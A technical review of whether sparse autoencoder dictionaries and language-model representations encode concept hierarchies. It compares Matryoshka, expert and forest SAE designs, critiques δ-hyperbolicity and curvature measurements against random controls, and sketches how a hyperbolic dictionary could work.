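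A tree can produce a power law. Suppose a taxonomy has ten branches per node and the edge-by-edge embedding gives each leaf one atom. The atoms then have nine directions of equal variance, 90 with a tenth of that variance and 900 with a hundredth. On average, the variance falls as 1/r, where r is a direction's rank by variance. Lengthening the edges at lower levels would flatten the slope towards the one Li and colleagues measured. But a flat collection of topics can give the same slope if some topics have many more atoms than others, so a power law does not show that the atoms form a tree. Li and colleagues say they have not explained where the structure comes from.

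The unevenness is also fairly mild. By the participation ratio, 100 directions that follow the layer-12 power law are worth about 70 equal ones.

Li and colleagues found clearer evidence of grouping by subject. They clustered latents by which ones fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, and separately clustered the atoms by direction. The agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations above chance. Atoms for code and mathematics formed one large region. Grouping into regions is a weaker property than hierarchy because it doesn't show whether one atom represents a broader version of another.

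### A direct test for hierarchies in SAEs

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked directly for parent–child relations. They trained six kinds of SAE on image representations from three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B). Each SAE had about 6,144 latents and kept 64 active per input.

To build a hierarchy from an SAE without one, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child fired strongly. They dropped latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, removed small fragments and latents with too many children, and deleted links that merely skipped a level. Seven measures then assess the result:

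| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How alike the images are on which a latent fires |
| Abstractness | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How alike the typical images of a parent's children are |
| Implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Dominance | When both fire, how often the parent fires at least as strongly |
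| Refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

As a check, they applied the first three to the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Abstractness was 0.94 out of 1, so it detects a real hierarchy.

The next table describes the graphs for CLIP, with values averaged over three training runs. Two rows are for Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each input from nested parts of the dictionary or the code. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of links divided by the number of latents below the top level.

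| SAE | Latents in graph | Links | Latents at each level, from the top | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 161; 1,880; 79; 1 | 1.5 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 1,683 | 84; 926; 2 | 1.8 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 371; 1,823; 949; 172; 22; 4 | 2.1 |

An ordinary TopK SAE already contains many sensible parent–child pairs. About a third of its latents enter the graph, and they score well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But 96% of these latents are in the top two levels, and the parents often fire when none of their children do.

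The strengths of parents and children are also inconsistent. Grandien and colleagues call part of this problem soft absorption, in which the parent stays active, unlike in ordinary absorption, but weakens as the child grows stronger. Every design they measured had many groups with this pattern.

Some links reflect words rather than categories. One graph for CLIP puts swimming pools and billiard tables under a shared concept of "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions. Another graph groups angels with birds.

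The results were similar for all three image models, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained rather than from the embeddings. Their comparison cannot rule out the geometry of the dictionary as a cause, because all six designs are Euclidean. The data are images, so the shallow graphs may be weak evidence about text.

### Concepts with two parents

In a tree, every concept has exactly one parent, but in the TopK graph the average child has 1.5. Some of the extra parents may be near-duplicates of each other, but multiple parents are also normal in human knowledge. WordNet allows them, so Nava and Wyart had to reduce it to a tree before testing their theory, by keeping only one parent for each noun.

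A tennis racket, for instance, is both a piece of tennis equipment and a kind of racket. Its relatives overlap in the same way:

| | Racket | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | tennis racket | tennis ball |
| Squash | squash racket | squash ball |

Suppose each item in the table is linked to its row heading and its column heading, and all four headings are linked to a common root. A tennis racket is then two steps from a squash racket, through "racket". Making this a tree requires removing each item's link to one of its two headings. If the sports stay as parents, the path from tennis racket to squash racket passes through the root and takes four steps. If the equipment headings stay, tennis rackets and tennis balls are four steps apart.

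A flat space can represent the hierarchy without such a choice. "Tennis", "squash", "racket" and "ball" each get a perpendicular unit vector, the root is at the origin, and each item is at the sum of its two parents. The squared distance between any two of the nine points then equals the number of steps between them. For example, tennis racket and squash racket differ by the "tennis" vector minus the "squash" vector, which has a squared length of 2. An SAE with four atoms can reconstruct all four items with k = 2.

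Such a structure is a lattice if any two concepts have a single narrowest concept above them and a single broadest one below. Many real concept systems are messier graphs with overlapping branches, and the volume argument is much weaker for them. A tennis racket, for example, belongs to two branches, so it would have to be close to two regions that hyperbolic space keeps separate. Hyperbolic space may still fit well if such cross-links are rare, but it has no obvious advantage if most concepts combine several independent properties.

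### Branching and the number of concepts

Exponential branching does not determine how deep a taxonomy goes inside a model, or how many of its concepts need an atom.

One limit on the depth of a concept hierarchy is how often its concepts occur. Suppose that a broad concept occurs in 1% of tokens and that every concept's occurrences divide equally among ten narrower ones. Five levels down, each concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, which is close to the threshold of about one in 12 million for the widest SAE of Templeton and colleagues. The sixth level would have a million concepts, each occurring only once in 100 million tokens. A network may represent rarer concepts than an SAE can find, though its training data also contains very few examples of them.

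The graphs from Grandien and colleagues show no sustained exponential growth either. In the deepest graph, the number of latents rises from 371 at the first level to 1,823 at the second, then falls to 949, 172, 22 and 4. This is weak evidence about CLIP itself, because a dictionary of 6,144 atoms is too small for the number of latents to keep growing fivefold at each level.

Reusing atoms also reduces how many a dictionary needs. Six independent properties with ten possible values each give a million combinations, but 60 atoms can describe them all, using six at a time. Not every taxonomy allows this, since the features that distinguish dog breeds are of little use for classifying legal citations. Even without reuse, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms, so each new level of an exponentially branching taxonomy adds about the same modest number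 of dimensions.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Designers who want an SAE to represent hierarchy can change its loss or its wiring and leave the space flat. The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues published in 2025, the first few atoms have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group containing them has to do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Grandien and colleagues used groups of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 atoms. The loss adds up the errors of all six reconstructions:

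L = ‖x − x̂₉₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₈₈‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖²

This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, the activation is *a* for most animals and *a* + *e* for elephants. If the smallest group contains only an "animal" atom along *a*, its squared error on elephants is 2 when the atom's latent does not fire and 1 when it fires with a value of 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every elephant. With the classic penalty, it also removes 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only when λ exceeds about 1.7.

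The small group is itself a narrow SAE, however, which exposes it to hedging, so its "animal" latent may again contain some "elephant".

A second version, from Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests the codes instead of the dictionary. It reconstructs each input from its 64 largest latents, then from its 128 largest, and so on up to all of them, with the most weight on the sparsest reconstruction. In tests by Grandien and colleagues, this was the only design with a substantial hierarchy below the second level, but its latents become clearly more specific between the first and second levels and hardly at all after that. Around 1,700 latents in the CLIP dictionary have a sibling that fires on more than half of the inputs where either of the two fires, so many of them may be redundant.

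The version with nested widths learned mostly abstract latents, and its child latents were broader than their parents about as often as they were narrower. Both versions reduced ordinary absorption, but soft absorption remained.

The next table gives the share of variance that each design left unexplained, with 64 active latents in every case.

| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
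| Matryoshka, nested widths | 10.7% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Expert SAE | 11.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.5% |

The Matryoshka SAEs usually reconstruct a little worse than TopK SAEs. They take only a little more compute to train, because each larger reconstruction can be built by adding atoms to the previous one. Once trained, a Matryoshka SAE runs like any other SAE.

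Another modified loss, from Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, did less well. It divides the latents into groups and halves the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. Li and Ren report less absorption in language models, but in the image tests their design was no better than TopK at representing hierarchy and often slightly worse.

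### A small SAE for every broad concept

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the geometry of Park and colleagues into the SAE itself. A standard TopK SAE handles broad concepts, and every one of its atoms has its own "expert", a small SAE for narrower concepts. An activation passes through it as follows:

1. The top-level SAE selects its 32 strongest latents, one of which might stand for "dog".
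2. Each selected latent switches on its expert, which projects the activation into a small subspace of four or eight dimensions.
3. The expert compares the result with 16 or 64 narrower atoms, such as breeds of dog, and keeps only the strongest.
4. It projects that atom back to full size and adds it to the broad atom, so "corgi" becomes "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.
5. The decoder sums the contributions of all 32 pairs.

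A narrow latent cannot fire unless its parent does, which rules out ordinary absorption between an expert and its own parent. The loss also includes a small penalty on the error of the top level alone, to keep the broad atoms meaningful. A second penalty discourages overlap between one broad latent's encoder row and another's atom. With this second penalty, well under 1% of latents were dead.

The design takes little compute because most experts stay off. For an activation with 2,304 entries, 16,384 broad latents take about 38 million multiplications. With 16 narrow atoms per expert and a four-dimensional subspace, the 32 active experts add about 0.6 million, or 1.6%. The SAE then has nearly 280,000 atoms. A flat encoder for that many would need about 640 million multiplications.

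Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B on Wikipedia text in many languages. With 64 narrow atoms per expert, the SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one that takes four times as much compute to run. It also showed less absorption on a test of whether a single latent can detect a token's first letter, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened.

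They also looked for latents that duplicate each other across languages. For each of 1,000 English sentences and its translations, they compared the eight strongest latents on the last token and counted those that appeared in only one set, a number from 0 to 16. For English and French, the average was 8.4 with experts and 9.8 without. The other five language pairs improved by a similar amount.

The reconstruction result is partly due to the expert SAE's longer code. Both SAEs select 32 top-level latents, but the experts can add another 32, and a larger k also reduces reconstruction error in flat dictionaries. When Grandien and colleagues compared the designs with 64 active latents each, the expert SAE did worse than TopK on all three image models.

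Their version also failed to learn a meaningful hierarchy. The children fired consistently with their parents, as the architecture requires, but they often responded to no recognisable concept, and hardly any were more specific than their parents. These tests used a much smaller expert SAE, with 361 experts, as well as larger subspaces and image data, and these differences may have affected the result. Muchane and colleagues show convincing examples from text, such as a "marriage" latent with narrower latents for divorce and engagement, but they do not measure how common such cases are.

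### A forest of linked SAEs

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, turn feature splitting into a way of finding hierarchies. They train four SAEs of increasing width together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and link each latent to a parent in the next narrower SAE:

1. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent in the narrower SAE whose encoder row is most similar to its own. The 20% with the weakest matches stay without a parent.
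2. Between these updates, all four SAEs learn to reconstruct the activations separately. An extra loss pushes each parent's contribution (its latent times its atom) towards the sum of its children's contributions.
3. Occasionally, at a rate of 5%, training swaps a parent's contribution for that of its children, so that the two become interchangeable.

Here, the children together replace their parent, whereas in Muchane and colleagues' work, a narrow child atom adds detail to its broad parent.

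The table compares the forest with four SAEs that were trained separately and then linked by similarity. The forest and the SAEs all used activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2-2B and about 50 active latents. The first two rows are for the widest SAE.

| | Forest | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Absorption | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Parent active when child is | 77% | 66% |
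| Child active when parent is | 43% | 34% |

The forest halves absorption with almost no loss of reconstruction. The benefit depends on width, and in the narrowest SAE absorption is slightly higher with the forest (1.7% against 1.2%). Training a forest takes about six hours, somewhat longer than training the four SAEs separately. Someone who needs only the widest SAE would have to train almost twice as many latents to use a forest.

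On another model, Qwen3-4B, a parent is active in only 35% of the cases where its child is active, compared with 31% for separate SAEs. Most of these links are therefore not hierarchical in the strict sense. Luo and colleagues do not know whether such mismatches come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

Their own variations suggest that a strict tree is a poor fit. Requiring every latent to have a parent increased the mismatch between parents and children from 21.3 to 24.0 on their scale, and allowing at most two children per parent increased it to 22.8. Part of the first increase may arise because the version that requires parents includes the hardest cases. None of the variations allows two parents, so a latent for tennis rackets could be placed under tennis or rackets, but not both.

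### Matching pursuit

At each step, a matching-pursuit SAE selects the atom whose inner product with the remaining activation is largest, then subtracts that atom's contribution. This keeps two overlapping atoms from both reconstructing the same part of the activation. Costa and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 to extract hierarchical features, since early steps can capture a broad concept and later steps its refinements.

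It had by far the lowest reconstruction error in the tests by Grandien and colleagues, leaving 6.1% of the variance unexplained on CLIP, compared with 11.0% for TopK. But its latents produced no hierarchy because too few pairs fired together. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by similarity instead, the parent was active in only 12% of the cases where the child was, and the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of links.

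The elephant example suggests why. Suppose the dictionary contains an "animal" atom along *a* and an "elephant" atom along *a* + *e*. The elephant atom matches an elephant's activation perfectly, so matching pursuit picks it first. Subtracting it leaves nothing, so "animal" does not fire. If the second atom is instead the refinement *e*, and the broad component is stronger, matching pursuit picks "animal" first and *e* second, as intended. However, the reconstruction loss does not favor this dictionary over the first.

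The search also takes a lot of computation. With 64 active latents, the encoder has to compare the dictionary with the remaining activation 64 times, one after another, while a TopK encoder makes only one comparison. Storing the inner products of all pairs of atoms in advance makes each step faster, but a dictionary of a million atoms has about 500 billion pairs to store.

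## Measuring whether a model's representations are hyperbolic

One way to look for tree structure in a model's representations is to start from a known hierarchy such as WordNet. Another is to ignore what the vectors mean and check whether the distances between them behave like distances in a tree. Several studies have used this second approach on language models and report hyperbolic geometry. However, the most common measure also gives low, tree-like scores to random points in a flat space with thousands of dimensions.

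### The four-point condition

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other, and call the three sums L, M and S, from largest to smallest. The δ of the four points is

δ = (L − M)/2,

and the δ-hyperbolicity of a larger set is the highest value that any four of its points reach. It is 0 if the distances fit a tree exactly.

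The small taxonomy from Nava and Wyart puts "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Flower and tree are two steps apart, as are bird and fish, and every other pair of leaves is four steps apart. The table compares these leaves with the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| | Four leaves | Four corners |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |
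| M | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| S | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| δ | 0 | 0.41 |

In the tree, the two larger sums are equal because both of those splits cross the path between "plant" and "animal" twice. In the square, only the diagonals give the largest sum.

A square ten times as wide has a δ ten times as large, so δ has no upper limit in the flat plane. In the hyperbolic plane it never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, according to *From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (2020). Because δ depends on the units of distance, researchers usually divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the set:

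relative δ = 2δ/diameter.

Relative δ lies between 0 and 1. A square of any size has a relative δ of 0.59, which is the highest value any set of points can have under Euclidean distance. This limit follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the six distances between four points.

### Token embeddings and word frequency

The best-known measurements for language models come from *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues computed relative δ from the straight-line distances between the input embeddings of each prompt's tokens, then averaged the results over the prompts. Across four models and four sets of maths problems, the averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. The researchers compare these with values of 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for random graphs and 0 for trees, and conclude that the embedding space has a strong tree-like structure.

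Comparing these scores with the sphere's makes them look more impressive than they are. A sphere can score near 1 when distances are measured along its surface, but the embeddings could not have scored above 0.59 in any arrangement.

Yang and colleagues also found that frequent words have shorter embedding vectors. In LLaMA3-8B, the average length is 0.35 for function words such as "to" and "is", 0.50 for general nouns such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.57 for specific words such as "dog" and "apple". This ordering is similar to that of a tree in the Poincaré ball, where general concepts are near the centre.

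Most of the contrast, though, is between function words and other words, and a function word like "to" is not a broader category that includes "dog". Testing for a hierarchy requires comparing general nouns like "animal" with specific words like "dog", and the evidence for a difference there is weaker. In LLaMA-13B, the general nouns have an average length of 1.494 and the specific words 1.501, with overlapping ranges. The general nouns are also two to three times as frequent, so frequency alone could explain the small differences in length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is a correlation.

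They also connect hyperbolic space with the power law of token frequencies, whose exponent is about 1.9. Their derivation assumes that tokens become exponentially sparser with distance from the centre, but this gives an exponent below 1. To get 1.9, the number of tokens has to increase with distance from the centre, as hyperbolic volume does. Even then, the derivation would show only that hyperbolic space can accommodate such frequencies, not that a model arranges its tokens this way.

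### Random points that score like a tree

If all the points in a set are equally far apart, L, M and S are equal for any four of them, so δ is exactly 0. Such points fit a tree, but the tree is a star, with every point attached directly to one centre. It has no intermediate levels and therefore no hierarchy.

Random points in high dimensions are nearly equidistant. For points with 4,096 independent entries drawn from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the calculation goes as follows:

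1. The squared distance between two points is a sum of 4,096 squared differences, which average 2 each. A typical distance is therefore √8,192, or 90.5, and the standard deviation is only about 1.
2. L, M and S are all close to 181. Each sum involves all four points, so differences in the lengths of the vectors almost cancel when one compares the sums. What remains is three nearly independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.
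3. The largest of three such errors exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average. The diameter of a set of 100 points is about 94, so a typical group of four has a relative δ of about 0.009.
4. The score of the whole set depends on its worst group. Among 100 points there are 3.9 million groups of four, and the largest value of L − M is roughly 6. This gives a relative δ of about 0.06.

Token embeddings, which have 4,096 entries in both models, scored 0.08 to 0.10 for LLaMA-7B and 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B. They are therefore about as tree-like as random noise, or slightly less.

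Real embeddings vary more in length than Gaussian points do, but this has little effect on relative δ. Four perpendicular vectors with the average lengths of the four word groups in LLaMA3-8B (0.353, 0.456, 0.499 and 0.569) have a relative δ of only 0.007.

Gilbert and Yim (2024) show in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* that δ approaches 0 for Gaussian points as the number of dimensions grows, and caution that a researcher could mistake such data for hyperbolic data. The triangles between the points remain fat, however. If the sides have length 1.41, their midpoints are 0.71 apart, whereas in a tree the corresponding points coincide where the three paths meet. This difference is hard to use as a test on embeddings because one must first choose the path between two vectors, and straight lines produce fat triangles in any data that do not lie on a line.

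*Gromov Hyperbolicity, Geodesic Defect, and Apparent Pairs in Vietoris-Rips Filtrations* (2021) proves that two sets with similar distances must have similar δ, which gives a general reason for the effect. Any nearly equidistant set therefore has δ close to 0. If all distances lie within 3% of a common value, relative δ is below 0.12 whatever the data represent.

The missing control would replace each prompt's embeddings with the same number of random vectors of the same dimension and lengths, then run the same algorithm. A stricter version would also match how much the real embeddings vary in each direction. As a different check, Yang and colleagues used a small neural network to embed random graphs of known hyperbolicity, and found that the scores of the embeddings correlated with those of the graphs. Their published reference values cover a sphere, graphs and trees, but not random points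 in thousands of dimensions.

### What a low score leaves open

A deep hierarchy can also score 0 in flat space. In the edge-by-edge embedding of the seven-level taxonomy, the distance between two leaves depends only on the level at which their branches meet, so the leaves satisfy the four-point condition exactly. A low δ cannot distinguish this taxonomy from a star or show that the data need a curved space. If anything, a low score computed from straight-line distances means that flat space already reproduces the tree-like pattern.

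The smallest sum contains the information that δ leaves out. In a tree, (M − S)/2 is the length of the stretch that separates the two closest pairs. It is 2 for the four leaves in the example and 0 for a star. One can therefore use the ratio

(L − M)/(L − S),

which biologists use to test whether genetic distances fit an evolutionary tree. The ratio is 0 for the four leaves and 1 for the square. For Gaussian points in high dimensions it averages one half, because the gap between the largest and middle errors is as large on average as the gap between the middle and smallest. A low average ratio would therefore be much better evidence of branching than a low δ.

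*Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) argues that δ was designed for spaces with unbounded distances and does not properly characterize finite graphs. For example, a square grid should count as Euclidean whatever its size, but its δ depends on its number of nodes. *Curvature as a tool for evaluating dimensionality reduction and estimating intrinsic dimension* (2025) favours scaled versions of δ, saying that they better separate data with truly negative curvature from data that merely meet the condition. Dividing by the diameter is one such scaling, but it does not solve the problem with Gaussian points.

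Noise can push the score the other way. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) starts from ringed trees, which have a constant δ at any size. Adding some random links between the leaves very likely raises δ to the order of the graph's diameter. A real hierarchy with some cross-links, such as a tennis racket with two parents, could therefore fail the test.

### Hidden states and hyperbolic fine-tuning

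Most SAEs decompose hidden states, the activations inside the network, rather than input embeddings. Yang and colleagues also measured the final hidden layer of Gemma-7B and found a relative δ of 0.22 to 0.31 on five datasets. That layer is much less tree-like than the embeddings, and its relative δ is more than a third of the maximum for flat distances.

The number of dimensions in use could explain the difference. By the same rough calculation as before, random points spread evenly over 100 to 200 dimensions would score about 0.2 to 0.3. If a few directions hold most of the variance in Gemma's final layer, as Quemy found in GPT-2 small, that would raise the score whether or not the hidden states encode a hierarchy.

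Yang and colleagues use their measurements to motivate HypLoRA, a hyperbolic version of the fine-tuning method LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices, so the output for an input x is Wx + BAx. HypLoRA maps x into hyperbolic space, applies BA there and maps the result back before adding it to Wx. The table gives average accuracy on the four sets of maths problems, weighted by the number of problems in each.

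| Model | Relative δ of embeddings | LoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08–0.10 | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08–0.10 | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11–0.12 | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06–0.08 | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | not given | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 80.8% | 88.3% |

On common-sense questions, HypLoRA improved the average by 1.8 to 4.0 points in three models. It did slightly worse than LoRA on MAWPS, the set of elementary problems, in five of the six models.

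These gains may well be real, but they are weak evidence that the representations are hyperbolic. Of the four models with a measured δ, Gemma-7B has the least tree-like embeddings and gained the most. LoRA's correction is also linear, while HypLoRA's depends non-linearly on the length of x, as Yang and colleagues prove. A flat correction with a similar dependence on length might achieve the same gains, and comparing HypLoRA with LoRA cannot rule this out. HypLoRA also has an extra setting to tune, the starting curvature. Changing it on Gemma3-4B lowered the average from 77.8% to 75.8%, a drop about half the size of the gain over LoRA.

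### Ollivier-Ricci curvature and HELM

Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures whether a graph spreads out or closes up around each link. Put one unit of sand on the neighbours of node i, divided equally, and do the same for node j. Let W be the smallest average distance that the first pile has to travel to become the second. The curvature between i and j is

κ = 1 − W/d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the number of links between them.

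In a triangle, i and j share a neighbour, so half of the sand stays in place and the other half moves one step, which gives W = 0.5 and κ = 0.5. On an infinite square grid, all the sand moves one step, so W = 1 and κ = 0. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, two thirds of the sand moves one step and the remaining third moves three steps, from a far neighbour of i to a far neighbour of j, so W = 5/3 and κ ≈ −0.67. Negative curvature means the neighbourhoods of linked nodes spread apart, as they do in a tree.

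In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to final-layer hidden states from several language models. They call these vectors token embeddings. For 1,000 text samples, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and computed the curvature of the resulting graphs. Most tokens had negative curvature, and the values varied widely.

This measurement needs a random control too. A large graph where every node has three randomly chosen neighbours has no root or levels, but short loops are rare in it, so the curvature is −0.67 around almost every link, the same as in the tree. The published curvature distributions cover only language models, so they don't show what curvature random vectors with the same number of neighbours would have.

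He and colleagues then built HELM, a family of language models that work in hyperbolic space throughout. Because the measured curvatures varied so much, one version sends tokens to "experts", subnetworks whose curvatures start at different values between −0.1 and −2.0. They trained HELM and comparable Euclidean models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

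| Model size (parameters) | Euclidean average | HELM average |
|---|---|---|
| 115 million | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 120 million (with experts) | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion (with experts) | 23.9% | 24.9% |

He et al. conclude that hyperbolic geometry improves reasoning. But all six models' average scores are within about a point of the 24% or so expected from guessing, given that one test offers five answers per question and the others usually offer four. The largest gap on any single test is 4 points on OpenbookQA, or about 20 of 500 questions. The results show that a hyperbolic language model with a billion parameters can be trained, but they are too close to chance to show that it reasons better.

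### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's hidden states. Researchers can compare geometries by training a Euclidean probe and a hyperbolic one on the same states and checking which better recovers a known structure.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) did this for grammar. A sentence's dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, for example an adjective to its noun. The hyperbolic probe projects BERT's hidden states linearly to 64 dimensions, maps them into the Poincaré ball and applies one more linear-style map. Training pushes the squared distance between two words towards the number of links between them in the tree. The table shows the percentage of links that each probe recovered.

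| Input to the probe | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Vectors with only positional information | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The first two rows are controls, and they make this study more convincing than the measurements of δ. The control inputs contain little grammar. A more powerful probe might have found grammar in them anyway, but the hyperbolic probe does slightly worse on them than the Euclidean one. Its advantage on BERT is largest for long sentences and disappears as the curvature approaches zero.

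The flat probe's lower scores are probably not due to a shortage of dimensions. With squared distances, the edge-by-edge embedding fits the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words exactly into 64 flat dimensions. Hyperbolic distance may be a better fit for the spacing of BERT's word vectors after a linear map. That would be a finding about how BERT represents grammar, and a dictionary of concepts might behave differently.

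Raj reports a larger difference in an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. He probed the hidden states of two 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5, a standard one and one trained for step-by-step reasoning. On 1,000 logic problems with one to five steps each, he used five-dimensional probes to predict how many steps apart two points in an argument were. In the last layer he tested, the hyperbolic probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.967 with the true distances in both models. The Euclidean probe's correlation was 0.955 for the standard model but only 0.488 for the reasoning model.

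These problems are chains without branches. As Raj points out, a chain fits perfectly into either geometry, so he attributes the difference to the reasoning model's hidden states. He found that their effective number of dimensions falls from 45.5 to 25.8 between layers 25 and 27, and he suggests that hyperbolic space accommodates this compression better. But a chain needs only one dimension, far fewer than 25.8.

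Another possible explanation is the change in the activations' lengths. Between the same two layers, their average length falls by 41% while the variance triples. Mapping vectors into the Poincaré ball squeezes long ones towards the edge, which could make a probe less sensitive to unusually long activations. A flat probe that first rescales every activation to the same length would test this. Up to layer 21, the ordinary flat probe scores about 0.97 on the reasoning model, so flat distances capture the order of the steps in most of the network. Raj calls the work preliminary and notes that he compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which may have affected the activations.

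### The atoms of a dictionary

None of these studies measures SAE atoms. Their results for token embeddings and hidden states do not apply directly to atoms, because the hidden states could look tree-like even if the atoms do not, or the reverse.

Measuring δ for a dictionary has the same problem as measuring it for embeddings. Random atoms in 4,096 dimensions are nearly equidistant, so their δ is close to 0. δ also depends on the width of the dictionary, because it reflects only the worst group of four atoms. By the calculation used for Gaussian points, δ would be about 0.06 for a hundred random atoms and more than 0.1 for ten million, although neither set has any structure.

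The ratio (L − M)/(L − S), averaged over many groups of four atoms, would be more informative. The control should consist of random atoms that vary as much in each direction as the real ones, since Li and colleagues found that real atoms vary much more in some directions than in others. Even a ratio well below the control's could come from feature splitting, which produces clusters of similar atoms and therefore a tree with a single level of branching. To establish a deeper hierarchy, one would have to show that these clusters form larger clusters over several levels.

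## How a hyperbolic dictionary would work

An SAE has to take in an ordinary vector and return one, whatever geometry it uses inside. The activations come from a flat space, and the next layer of the language model applies linear maps to them. Current SAEs, such as those in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also use a linear decoder. Curvature could enter through a training penalty on where the atoms lie, through the code the encoder produces, or through the rule that combines the atoms.

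No one seems to have published an SAE with a hyperbolic dictionary. *Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning for Hierarchical 3D Point Cloud Embedding* (2025) includes an SAE for features of 3D shapes, but its decoder is a linear layer with 2,560 ordinary atoms. Most of the necessary parts exist in other systems.

### Maps between flat and hyperbolic space

The tangent space at the centre of the Poincaré ball is a flat space that contains every velocity with which a point could leave the centre. It has as many dimensions as the ball, so an activation can serve as a tangent vector. The exponential map sends a tangent vector v to a point in the ball, and the logarithmic map reverses this. For a curvature of −1, Colombo and Ayoughi (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, use these forms:

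exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

log₀(p) = artanh(‖p‖) · p/‖p‖

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so even a very long vector lands inside the ball. For example, (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5 and lands at (0.54, 0.72), which is 3 hyperbolic units from the centre. A vector twice as long lands 6 units out in the same direction, because the maps change only a vector's length.

They also keep distances from the centre in proportion, but not distances between other pairs of points. *Extrinsic Methods for Coding and Dictionary Learning on Grassmann Manifolds* (2014) raises this objection to working in one fixed tangent space. The paper concerns a different family of curved spaces, but the objection applies equally to hyperbolic space.

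### A hyperbolic penalty with a linear decoder

The most conservative design keeps the forward pass of an ordinary TopK SAE, where z = TopK(Wx + b) and x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

During training, each atom also has a point in the ball, pⱼ = exp₀(aⱼdⱼ). The number aⱼ sets the atom's depth in the hierarchy. Without it, all the points would lie at the same distance from the centre, because every atom has length 1. An added loss term pulls each child's point towards its parent's and pushes unrelated points apart. After training, one can discard the points.

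This design is a construction for explanation. The prior suggested in the LessWrong series acts on the latents and not on the atoms. The nearest working system comes from Kaushik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Representations via Hyperbolic Geometry*. They train a small network, the adaptor, that converts a model's embeddings into shorter or longer ones. During training, they map its outputs into hyperbolic space and compute a contrastive loss there. For an item i and a related item j, the loss is

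−log( e^(−d(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(−d(i,k)/τ) ),

where d is hyperbolic distance, τ is a constant and the sum covers all the other items in the batch. If the related item is 1 unit away and a single unrelated one is 3 units away, the loss with τ = 1 is 0.13. It falls further as the unrelated item moves away. Once training ends, Kaushik and colleagues drop the map and use the adaptor's outputs as ordinary vectors.

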